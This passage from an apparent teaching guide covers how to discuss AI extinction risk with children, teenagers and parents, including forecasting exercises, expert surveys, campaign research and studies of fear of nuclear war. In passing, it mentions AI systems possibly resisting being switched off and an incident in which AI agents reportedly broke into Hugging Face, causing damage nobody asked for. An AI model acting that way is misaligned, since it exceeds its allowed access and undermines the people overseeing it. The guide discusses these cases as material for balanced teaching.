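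The middle of the line is ambiguous, because one person may stand there after weighing two strong arguments and another because she has no idea. Living Democracy's *Controversial issues in the curriculum* solves this by labelling three walls "agree", "disagree" and "don't know". This version suits AI risk well, since "don't know" is often the most accurate answer a newcomer can give.

People also need time to study and reflect before they take a place on the line. Otherwise, their positions only show what they believed when they arrived. High Tech High Graduate School of Education's *Taking a Stand on Controversial Issues* has students study historical material first, then write privately about the statement.

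The main weakness of the line exercise is that everyone can see where everyone else is standing. If pupils already drift towards the majority view in groups of four, a shy thirteen-year-old is unlikely to stand alone at one end of a classroom. The teacher can collect the written numbers, shuffle them and hand them out again, so that each pupil stands at someone else's number and explains why a person might hold that view. The teacher should stay off the line at least until the exercise is over, because deciding whether to disclose a view takes more thought than the exercise allows.

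### Forecasting and the Brier score

In a forecasting exercise, people estimate the probability that something will happen, then find out whether it did. This is useful for teaching AI risk because it gets people used to saying "70%" instead of "definitely" and shows them the consequences of overconfidence. The AI Safety Awareness Project (2025) included forecasting in its free 90-minute public workshops.

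1. Write five to ten questions that will have a clear answer soon. "Will AI get better this year?" is too vague. "Will this image generator label at least eight of our ten countries correctly?" has an answer within minutes, and "Will our school publish a written AI policy by the last day of term?" has one within weeks.
2. Everyone privately writes down a probability for each.
3. In small groups, people compare their numbers and give reasons. They may then change their forecasts.
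4. Once the answers are known, everyone works out their own score.

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the forecast is a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A low score is good. Suppose two pupils predict that the image generator will get at least eight countries right, and it fails. The one who said 90% scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The one who said 60% scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, less than half as much, although both of them expected it to succeed.

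| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The confident pupil would have scored better if the generator had succeeded, so you need several forecasts to show why admitting uncertainty improves scores. If six out of ten events happen, someone who said 90% every time scores 0.01 six times and 0.81 four times, an average of 0.33. Someone who said 60% every time scores 0.16 six times and 0.36 four times, a better average of 0.24.

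Older students can prove that this isn't a coincidence. If an event's real probability is *p* and somebody forecasts *f*, the average score over many such events is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Forecasters can't change the last term, which comes from the event's unpredictability. They can only reduce (*f* − *p*)², which is zero when the forecast equals the real probability. In the example, forecasting 90% when the real probability is 60% adds 0.3², or 0.09, which is the difference between 0.33 and 0.24.

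Playing it safe by always saying 50% doesn't earn a good score either. If nine of the ten events happen, someone who says 90% each time averages 0.09, while someone who always says 50% averages a worse 0.25. People score better when they are as sure as their evidence allows.

One good score proves very little, because a reckless forecaster can be lucky. The class would need many forecasts to judge *calibration*, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Pupils could collect every event that anyone gave about an 80% chance and check whether roughly eight in ten happened.

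The score doesn't work for forecasts of human extinction. Nobody would be left to score them if it happened, so the only outcome anyone could enter is 0, and the lowest forecast would always win, however bad the reasoning behind it. Being good at predicting what an image generator will do this afternoon also doesn't make someone a reliable judge of what AI will do this century. If a class asks why experts can't settle their disagreement by keeping score, this is a large part of the answer.

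### "Are we all going to die?"

Sooner or later a learner will ask this, often while the teacher is packing up. Most adults will want to say "Don't worry, that's not going to happen," but nobody knows that, and saying it ends the conversation. In their newspaper column, Bernard and McNall argue that a child who hears this reply stays just as anxious and learns not to bring the worry to that adult again. They cite no studies for this, but AACAP's *Terrorism and War*, advice from American child psychiatrists, says that children usually know when an adult isn't being honest.

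Another adult might explain everything, including how misalignment could lead to extinction and what odds various experts give. All of it may be true, but a nine-year-old can't use most of it, and it may give him new fears. AACAP warns against overloading children with information. Child Mind Institute's *Helping Children Cope With Frightening News* recommends being ready to answer questions about upsetting details but not prompting those questions.

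Bernard and McNall suggest asking first, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?" They say the real fear is often smaller and more specific than the news. In MPR News' *What to say to kids when the news is scary* (2022), a woman remembers hearing the words "guerrilla warfare" in news reports as a child and planning where in her closet she would hide when the gorillas came. Information about the war would not have helped her until somebody found out that she was afraid of gorillas.

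A child who asks about AI may be thinking of something very different from what the adult has in mind. He might think that the voice assistant in the kitchen is listening for a signal, or he might have heard his mother say that AI will take her job. According to the Royal Children's Hospital's *Discussing distressing news events with children*, children's distress about the news often comes from a fear that the same thing will happen to them and the people they love.

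In *How to Talk With Kids About Tragedies & Other Traumatic News Events*, written for the American Academy of Pediatrics, Schonfeld says adults can start by asking what a child of any age has heard. He recommends giving basic facts without graphic detail, and more information to older children who want it. He also warns against being too vague, even with very young children. AACAP cautions against forcing children to talk before they're ready. If a child shrugs at the question, the adult can give a short answer and leave it there.

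Research on children who have lived through floods, wars and injuries suggests something similar. Afzal, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic literature review of the relationship between parenting responses...*, examined 27 papers and found more signs of post-traumatic stress in children whose parents avoided discussing what had happened. Sloover, Stoltz and van Ee (2023), in *Parent–Child Communication About Potentially Traumatic Events*, concluded from 26 studies that talking seems mostly to help, depending on how sensitively parents respond. But they also cite evidence that constant talk goes with poorer adjustment, so dwelling on the event together may also do harm. Most of the studies in the first review measured parents' behaviour and children's symptoms at the same time, so a child's distress may have changed how the parents talked. Living through a flood or a war is also very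 different from hearing a frightening forecast.

Some of the advice on talking to children about frightening news doesn't apply to AI. Child Mind Institute suggests telling children how unusual an event such as a shooting is, but there are no past human extinctions from which to work out the odds. In their sample answer about AI, Bernard and McNall tell the child that worried experts are "slowing down and adding more safety checks right now". But company heads disagree about whether to slow down, and a child who later hears that a company has sped up will feel misled. "Lots of people are working on making it safer" will stay true for longer.

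AACAP also advises adults not to argue if a child finds comfort in thinking that a danger is far away. So if a nine-year-old says "The scientists will stop it", the teacher can let that pass. But she shouldn't say it herself, because the child would take it as a promise.

### What to say to a 9-year-old and a 16-year-old

Suppose a nine-year-old, asked what he has heard, says his cousin told him that robots will kill everyone by Christmas. A teacher could answer:

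> "I'm glad you told me. There's no robot army coming at Christmas, so your cousin got that wrong. Some people who know a lot about AI worry that one day it could get too powerful to control and hurt a lot of people. Others who know a lot about it think that's very unlikely. Nobody knows for sure, but it isn't happening now, and you're safe here today. Lots of grown-ups are working on making AI safer, so you don't have to fix it yourself. You can ask me about this again whenever you like."

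The statement about being safe today draws on a finding cited in *Parental Factors Associated with Child Post-traumatic Stress Following Injury* that children had more symptoms after a traumatic event if their carers didn't discuss it or didn't express confidence in the child's safety. A teacher can usually be confident that a child is safe today, even though she can't promise anything about the next fifty years. If the boy had been worried about the voice assistant in the kitchen, she could have talked about that without mentioning extinction.

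It's better to answer a 16-year-old's question before asking one in return. A teenager who asks a direct question and gets another question back may think the adult is dodging it. Common Sense Media's *Explaining the News to Our Kids* recommends addressing teenagers' concerns without dismissing or minimising them.

> "I don't know, and nobody else does either. Some leading researchers think there's a real chance that AI could kill everyone. Others who understand it just as well think that's very unlikely. They mostly disagree about how powerful AI will get and whether people will be able to control it. I can explain the best argument on each side, today or another time. What have you heard about it, and is any of it worrying you?"

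If the question comes up in front of a class, the teacher should give everyone a short version of the answer and ask the pupil "Which part is bothering you?" privately afterwards. Few pupils want to describe their fears to thirty classmates, and the classmates don't need to hear every detail. A teacher who admits to being worried should make sure the pupil doesn't end up comforting her.

Some children will ask again the next day. AACAP points out that a child who keeps repeating a question may want reassurance rather than more information, so calmly repeating the same short answer is usually better than giving a longer one. It also recommends that schools and parents tell each other what they have discussed and what a child fears. If the child continues to sleep badly, has an intense fear of death or won't leave his parents to go to school, he should see a doctor or a mental health professional.

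## Teaching a disputed risk without campaigning

A child who asks whether everyone is going to die will probably believe what a trusted adult says next. Session leaders therefore have a good deal of influence, and many people who write or fund material about AI would like to use it. Some want the public to demand regulation, and others want people to buy AI products.

### What counts as success

A teacher succeeds when people have better reasons for whatever they conclude, whereas an advocate needs more of them to reach a particular conclusion, such as that governments should pause AI development.

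Suppose a speaker explains misalignment to 30 parents and describes a proposal to pause AI development. Before the talk, 20 support the pause. Afterwards only 15 do, because five now doubt that anyone could enforce it in other countries. An advocate for the pause has lost five supporters, but a teacher would want to know whether the five had good grounds for their doubts and whether the other 15 could answer those doubts.

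Advocacy is a normal part of politics, and advocates can be scrupulous about facts. But people choose to attend a campaign meeting and can leave, while pupils have to sit through a lesson given by someone who marks their work. For roughly this reason, the Education Act 1996 forbids schools in England from promoting partisan political views.

You are probably campaigning rather than teaching if it would feel like a failure when someone understands everything you explain and still disagrees with you.

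### Open and settled questions

Teachers want pupils to reach particular conclusions on some questions, such as what seven times eight is, so they have to decide which questions to leave open. The philosopher Michael Hand proposed a test for this in a 2008 article, "What Should We Teach as Controversial?" He argued that a question is open if people can hold opposing answers without going against reason. The idea came from an earlier philosopher, Robert Dearden.

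Hand rejected the alternative of calling a question open whenever people disagree about it, because people disagree about almost everything, including whether vaccines cause autism. Under that rule, any group could make a settled question count as open by arguing loudly enough.

Diana Hess, who studies classroom discussion, pointed out that questions can move from open to settled and back. Whether women should vote was an open question in 1900 and is now settled. In *The Political Classroom* (2015), she and Paula McAvoy argued that a question of fact is open only if the evidence hasn't settled it, while a question of policy is open if it is a live issue in courts, elections or parliaments.

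*False balance* means presenting two positions as evenly matched when the evidence strongly favours one of them, as when a lesson gives equal time to a doctor and someone who blames vaccines for autism. The opposite mistake is to present an open question as settled. A teacher can easily make both mistakes in a session on AI risk, because the sentence "AI could cause human extinction" combines several claims.

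| Claim | How to teach it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Some leading researchers fear that AI will cause human extinction. | As settled | They have said so publicly. |
| Nobody has shown that this is impossible. | As settled | Sceptics have given reasons to think it unlikely, but no proof. |
| The chance is at least 10%. | As open | Informed people give very different odds, and there are no past cases to count. |
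| Governments should make AI companies slow down. | As open | Politicians are arguing about it now, and the answer depends on values as well as facts. |

A teacher misleads the class by presenting the first claim as open, because it is a matter of record. The third is still disputed, and teaching it as either true or false is campaigning.

### What the expert surveys show

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, an American research group. Their most quoted question asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the 2023 survey, half of respondents said 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The next survey took place in December 2024, and its results came out only in September 2026. The median answer had risen to 10% and the mean was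 18%, according to the Czech website SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. This means that half of the 1,489 respondents said 10% or more, while some very high answers raised the mean.

It would be wrong to tell a class that "AI researchers think there's a 10% chance AI will kill everyone". The survey question behind that figure also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose their power. Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. The rise from 5% to 10% between the two surveys doesn't prove that anyone changed their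 mind, because the surveys may have reached different kinds of people.

News reports can blur the figures further. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the article gives the period as "this decade", which would end about six years sooner. Older pupils enjoy finding slips like this, and it's good practice in careful reading.

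A pupil who asks a chatbot will probably hear "about 10%" as well. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models had probably picked up the published surveys in training, so their agreement only repeats evidence the class already has.

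Experts also disagree about which dangers matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. More than half of the AI researchers in another recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*), but their support doesn't settle the political question of whether to do so.

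### Is the disagreement reasonable?

An issue passes Hand's test only if each side has sound reasons, so a spread of survey answers isn't enough. The best evidence about those reasons is Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which divided the experts into those who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent.

The groups had more in common than their names suggest. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, and 35% thought we can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly. Some experts evidently think the risks deserve attention but are often exaggerated.

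Field asked people how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than the people checking them. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the scepticism could also come first, since someone who finds the whole idea implausible has little reason to read about it. We can't tell which from his sample. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers who replied came from the fellowship programme that paid for his study.

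Some sceptics know the arguments well, including two who spoke to Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that predictions of extinction are too vague to be proved wrong, as scientific claims must be. Eric Xing, a professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks an AI system would struggle to make a deadly virus because so many steps have to go right in the right order. A worried researcher could reply to Khlaaf that people can test individual steps of the argument, such as whether systems resist being switched off, even though nobody can test the conclusion. She could tell Xing that a much more capable system might manage what today's can't. Reasonable people could still disagree after hearing these replies.

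So the size of the risk passes Hand's test, and a teacher should leave the question open. The teacher can still point out a bad argument about it without taking a side on the conclusion.

When a question is open, it's better to show a class several estimates, with the reasons behind each, than to bring in one speaker from each extreme. Field mentions that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, puts it below 1%. A class that heard only those two would think experts are split into two equal camps, when most of the answers in the surveys lie between them.

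### The argument for including extinction

An open question may still not be the best use of a lesson. The case for spending time on extinction depends on five premises.

1. Education should prepare people to judge important public questions.
2. Whether AI could cause human extinction is an important public question that informed people take seriously.
3. Learners will come across the claim whether or not a teacher raises it.
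4. They will judge it better with some teaching than without any.
5. A session can cover it without doing serious harm or pushing out something more valuable.

If all five are true, the subject belongs in some sessions, though the argument doesn't say how much time it should get.

Few teachers would dispute the first premise. The second depends on informed people taking the claim seriously. The severity of extinction is not enough to support it, because the same reasoning would justify lessons on any invented disaster that was big enough.

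The third is much stronger than it was a few years ago. In September 2026, American news sites ran stories in which AI company employees warned that everyone could die. But the third is still weak for six-year-olds, because many of them haven't heard such warnings.

The fourth premise is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on claims about extinction. The nearest evidence comes from lessons about chatbots. French pupils became better at spotting poor questions and answers, while Estonian students only became more suspicious. Critics mostly attack the fifth premise.

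### Justin Reich's objection

Reich, the MIT researcher who thinks present harms give schools enough to do, also distrusts the people giving the warnings. He told Klein that the heads of AI companies are dishonest, self-motivated and "really bad at predicting the future". Klein adds that some critics suspect these executives of wanting regulation to keep out competitors, or of using the danger to advertise how powerful their products are.

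Reich is right that a class shouldn't believe in a danger because a chief executive says so. But the worry also has serious supporters who don't run companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023, largely so that he could criticise it freely. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate this probability, and a teacher should quote that alongside the number.

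People who don't run companies can also have a stake, such as those with books to sell or those who work for charities whose donors worry about extinction. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of a recent series of interviews to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her, SMARTmania reports. Companies that would lose money from a slowdown also have a motive to play down the danger. Because almost everyone has some motive, the class can't dismiss arguments on that basis alone and at some point has to look at the arguments themselves.

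Reich's point about time is harder to answer. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger version, in which talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing today. It is said to do this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate, and turning companies' and politicians' attention to future systems.

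They doubt both steps. Investment in AI grew while people were talking about extinction, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk had attracted investment, some of the money could go towards fixing present problems. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so a reader who asks about motives, as Reich does, should ask about Uuk's too.

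### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content rather than tone. Everyone then rated different dangers.

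The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on ratings of present harms. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, regardless of what they had read.

The word "consistent" matters because the experiments gave different results. In the second, people who saw the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Once the researchers allowed for the number of things they tested, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for ruling out chance. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop. In the first, people who saw the headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. The results are good evidence against a large distracting effect, but the paper's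 title is firmer than the findings justify. So is the conclusion of the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

The experiments also measured only what people think after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that they leave open whether talk of extinction draws away funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Teachers face a smaller version of this problem because lesson time is limited. Spending 15 minutes on extinction may leave pupils just as concerned about deepfakes, but it takes up time that could be used to explain how to report one.

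Reich's objection is therefore a good argument for spending most or all of the time on present harms when a teacher has only one short lesson or is teaching young children. It doesn't justify refusing to discuss extinction with teenagers who have already read about it. They will keep thinking about it anyway and rely on whatever help they find online.

### An evening at Harvard

One study shows what can happen when an audience hears a committed, well-informed speaker. Nate Soares, president of the Californian non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. He co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience did so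 for another 13.

Kestin collected counterarguments and common questions from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. For example, he asked whether chatbots might be easier to align than older kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and may interpret human values better.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience anonymously before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. The researchers adapted the main question from the AI Impacts one, but told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the midpoints to calculate averages.

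The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The share who felt very or completely confident in their answer rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority went from 93% to 96%.

Newcomers moved most.

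| Knew about the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the differences between them appeared during the evening. Similarly, Field found that AI experts' opinions hardly moved after they read a short passage. People who already know the arguments learn less from hearing them again.

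The study has many limitations. Soares gave the talk, Kestin hosted it, and the two of them wrote the study. There was no comparison group. People had chosen to come to a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was already 50%, far above the researchers' 5% or 10%. They may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though anonymity would have reduced it. The "60%" of newcomers is nine people, and two people account for the fall among the experts. Soares and Kestin asked people how much they had known beforehand only after the event, when a good talk could have made them feel that they had known very little. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

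Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of this, but they are less cautious in interpreting the rise in confidence, which was largest among the newcomers, at 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They read it as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about them. That may be right, but the newcomers knew little about a question that divides experts and became surer of their answer after an hour with an advocate for one side, so a teacher might well have hoped for less confidence.

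The evening was a modest success as advocacy, but we can't tell whether it succeeded as teaching, because the surveys had no question about people's reasons. Nine newcomers may have understood the argument for the first time and responded sensibly, or they may have liked the speaker. We would have learned much more by asking each of them for the best argument against Soares than by asking for another percentage.

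### Research on how to mobilise people

Campaigners have done more than educators to find out how the public responds to messages about AI risk. Their research can be useful in a classroom, provided the teacher remembers that it was done for campaigning.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want the public to press for AI regulation. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages.

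Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second last in most groups of the public. Among people aged 18 to 24, however, it came fourth of six. The researchers think people shut out reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

The method can only rank messages against one another. A message that came last might still have persuaded people, and Roniger's frightening article did raise her readers' estimates of the risk. The method also can't show whether anyone understood the messages or acted on them.

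A teacher could reasonably use the ranking to choose where to begin, since people who care about jobs will listen to a session that starts with jobs. But teachers should not follow Trippenbach and colleagues' recommendation to make use of the *availability heuristic*, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. The paper points to the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, and says that such stories help to raise the public importance of AI however common the harm is. Campaigners may see this as a way to get attention, but a teacher should correct the habit by saying what is known about how often such things happen and admitting when nobody knows.

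Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard a script about AI risk in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to fear a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that many participants, most of whom hadn't heard of the incident, were horrified.

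The firm doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the break-in may not explain the whole result. Still, it makes sense that a real event would persuade people who don't trust company heads. Reich might also approve of leaving the company heads out.

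The rest of the recommended script shows how advocacy differs from teaching. It goes from present problems to the break-in, then to future catastrophes, and ends with a list of regulations to support. The break-in is good evidence that agents can do damage nobody asked for and that their makers can be slow to notice. It's much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, and a listener who has just been horrified may not notice the difference. A teacher could use the first three parts in the same order, but should stop after the break-in to ask what it does and doesn't prove, and let the class debate the regulations.

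A smaller study shows how easily a short text can raise concern about AI risk. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson asked 100 Americans to read one of four such texts. Twenty were his friends and family, and he paid the other 80 to take part. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, and 79% said the reading had made them more concerned. A story about people gradually losing control scored highest, but the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance.

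Wilson concludes that public opinion is very easy to influence. But he had no comparison group, and he asked people whether the text had changed their minds instead of measuring their views before and after. His answer options included three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned", which reveals the result he was hoping for. If the result holds up, it should worry a teacher slightly, because people who change their minds after three minutes of reading have probably not had time to weigh both sides.

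Wilson also says that, in his experience, people are sceptical about AI risk because they don't understand it. That is sometimes true, but a teacher who believes it of every sceptic will treat each objection as a misunderstanding and won't notice when a pupil's objection is a good one.

The Center for AI Safety gives gentler advice to people who want to talk about AI risk. It tells them to listen first, avoid scripts and admit what they don't know, which is all good teaching practice. But it also suggests treating other people's concerns as "natural entry points" for sharing one's own perspective. For example, a worry about biased hiring programs becomes a way to bring up misalignment. The two are connected, but a parent who asks about biased hiring should get an answer to that question before the conversation moves to misalignment.

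| What the campaign research suggests | What a teacher may do | What a teacher shouldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and children interest people more than extinction. | Start with the subjects the audience cares about. | Use them as bait for a talk on something else. |
| Vivid stories get attention. | Tell one true story and say how common such cases are, if anyone knows. | Pick the most upsetting story because it is upsetting. |
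| A real incident convinces people better than company heads do. | Teach the July break-in as a case to analyse. | Present it as proof that a catastrophe is coming. |
| A few minutes of reading can raise concern. | Include the best counterargument in the same session. | Report the rise in concern as learning. |

### Who paid, and who is speaking

Nearly everyone with the time and money to write lessons about AI has an opinion about it. Companies sell AI, and many safety charities exist because their founders fear a catastrophe. A school that refused material from all of them would have little to use, so it's more practical to find out who is behind the material and tell the audience.

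A teacher can ask who paid for a lesson, whether the funder could change its contents, and what the funder would like people to do afterwards. Then she can look for what is missing. A lesson paid for by an AI company may cover how to write prompts but not whether to use the product at all. One from a safety charity may explain misalignment well but not mention anyone who thinks the danger is small. The teacher can take ten seconds to tell the audience, "A charity that campaigns for AI regulation wrote this activity, and I've added a page by someone who disagrees with them." If the provider won't say who paid for the lesson, she should use a different one.

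A visiting speaker can be good for a class even if he is thoroughly one-sided, because people often explain an argument best when they believe it. The host then has to supply the other side. Kestin's preparation is a good model, especially the way he collected objections beforehand. But putting objections to a speaker doesn't replace having someone there who believes them, because the speaker always gets the last word. If there is room for two guests, it's better to choose people who can explain each other's positions than the two who disagree most. If there is only one, the class could read a sceptic's case before the visit, or argue both sides themselves the following week in a structured academic controversy. Every speaker should also expect to be asked what would change their mind.

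Some teachers think they should never reveal their own opinions, because pupils may simply copy them. Others think that hiding a view is slightly dishonest and rarely works, since pupils can guess it from the teacher's tone or choice of examples. Hess and McAvoy leave the decision to the professional judgement of the teacher, who has to consider the pupils and the purpose of the lesson.

For AI risk, it seems best not to volunteer a view before or during the discussion. If teenagers ask afterwards, the teacher can tell them, as long as she gives a reason they could argue with:

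> "I think the danger is big enough to worry about, mainly because I don't see how we'd check the work of something much cleverer than us. Plenty of people who know more than I do think I'm wrong. You can get full marks for either view if you explain your reasons."

She can also decline to share her opinion, provided she says why and treats every pupil who asks the same way. Declining is usually wiser with younger children, because a nine-year-old is likely to take his teacher's opinion as fact.

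A teacher should disclose her affiliations, even if she keeps her opinions private. If she volunteers for a group that wants to pause AI, or her husband works for a company that sells it, she should tell the school before she plans the session and the parents before she starts speaking.

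## Fitting the session to children, teenagers, parents and community groups

Parents and children need different sessions because they often have different worries. A father may want to know whether his job will last. His fourteen-year-old daughter may have read that AI will kill everyone, and her little brother may believe that the tablet is watching him.

### What makes a topic age-appropriate

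A topic is *age-appropriate* if it suits what a child can reason about, what she can do about it, and what she has already heard. Her age is only a rough guide to these, and a topic often suits her in some of these ways but not others.

A twelve-year-old who has never heard of fake nudes can understand how people make them and can refuse to forward one, so a teacher should raise the subject before he comes across it. A seven-year-old whose brother has told her that robots will kill everyone can't follow an argument about loss of control, and she can't do anything about it. But she has heard the claim, so an adult should give her a short answer, without turning it into a lesson for the rest of the class.

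Adults have good reason to raise a danger first if children can act on it, and to respond if children have heard about it but can't act on it. Most fourteen-year-olds can follow the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and many have heard the claim, but they can't prevent it. That justifies covering the topic briefly and honestly, but not spending half a term on it.

A teacher can check what a child can reason about by asking him to repeat what he heard in his own words. If the teacher says that something might happen one day and the child repeats it as "it's going to happen", he isn't ready for a discussion of probabilities.

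The ages below are judgements, not research findings.

| Age | What to raise | What to leave until a child asks |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | Computers can be wrong, and pictures and voices can be fake. Tell a grown-up if something upsets you. | Sexual fakes, loss of control, extinction |
| 8–10 | A score can reward the wrong thing. A chatbot can sound sure and be wrong. Families can agree a code word. | Sexual fakes, extinction |
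| 11–13 | Fake nudes and whom to tell. Real cases of misalignment. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI could become. | The odds of extinction |
| 14 and over | Every step from misalignment to extinction, and the reasons people doubt each one. | Detailed scenarios of how people might die |

### A rule to test: nothing extreme for the young

Many schools would prefer a simpler rule of leaving out extreme risks below a certain age. Research on children and nuclear war offers a way to test that rule. In the early 1980s, schools in North America were deciding whether to teach about a danger that could end humanity, that children couldn't prevent, and that experts argued about. One difference from AI is that teachers didn't have to show that nuclear weapons could kill people, because the weapons had already destroyed two cities. Many informed people doubt that AI could cause human extinction.

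The rule assumes that young children won't know about the danger until an adult tells them. But Education Week (1983) reported a study of 1,100 American pupils aged roughly 10 to 18 in which 40% said they had known about nuclear developments before they were 12. The older pupils were relying on memory, so the figure is rough. Few seem to have learned about such things from teachers. In a Stanford University study of more than 950 Californian high-school students, 45% named television as their most important source on international affairs and only 10% named school, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

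Children just below a typical age cut-off may have been the most frightened. Schell (1986), in *Nuclear Issues and Student Anxiety*, a master's thesis from British Columbia, notes that many surveys found fear of nuclear war peaked at about age 12. In Finland, 79% of 12-year-olds listed war among their three greatest fears, compared with 48% of 18-year-olds. One explanation she reports is that children of 10 to 12 are starting to feel for other people's suffering and care a great deal about justice, but haven't yet learned to cope with such thoughts. A rule against raising the subject before age 14 would have left these children to deal with it alone.

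*Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) describes a survey of 913 Californians aged 11 to 19, in which 51% had never spoken to their parents about nuclear war. In Sweden, 63% of teenagers seldom or never discussed their worries about nuclear war with anyone, and only 17% thought adults were very worried.

There is little evidence about younger children. Beardslee, a Harvard psychiatrist who co-led one of the earliest studies, found only anecdotes about children under 11, such as filmed discussions and reports from primary teachers. These show that some young children worried, but not how many.

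The best figures come from an Australian survey of 1,243 people aged 4 to 19, which Slee and Cross report in *Living in the nuclear age*. The youngest mostly feared animals and the supernatural, while older ones feared war and social embarrassment. Overall, 67.4% said they were afraid of nuclear war. *Children's and Adolescents' Fears and the Threat of Nuclear War*, which seems to describe the same survey, explains that children circled "yes" or "no" for each of 37 fears, so the figure doesn't show how severe or lasting their fear was.

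### What the nuclear surveys measured

The way a question was asked could change the answer. Schell reports that when researchers asked the 913 Californians to name their three greatest worries, only 9% mentioned war of any kind. When the same pupils rated a list of 20 worries, 58% said they were worried or very worried about nuclear war. It came third, after a parent's death and bad grades.

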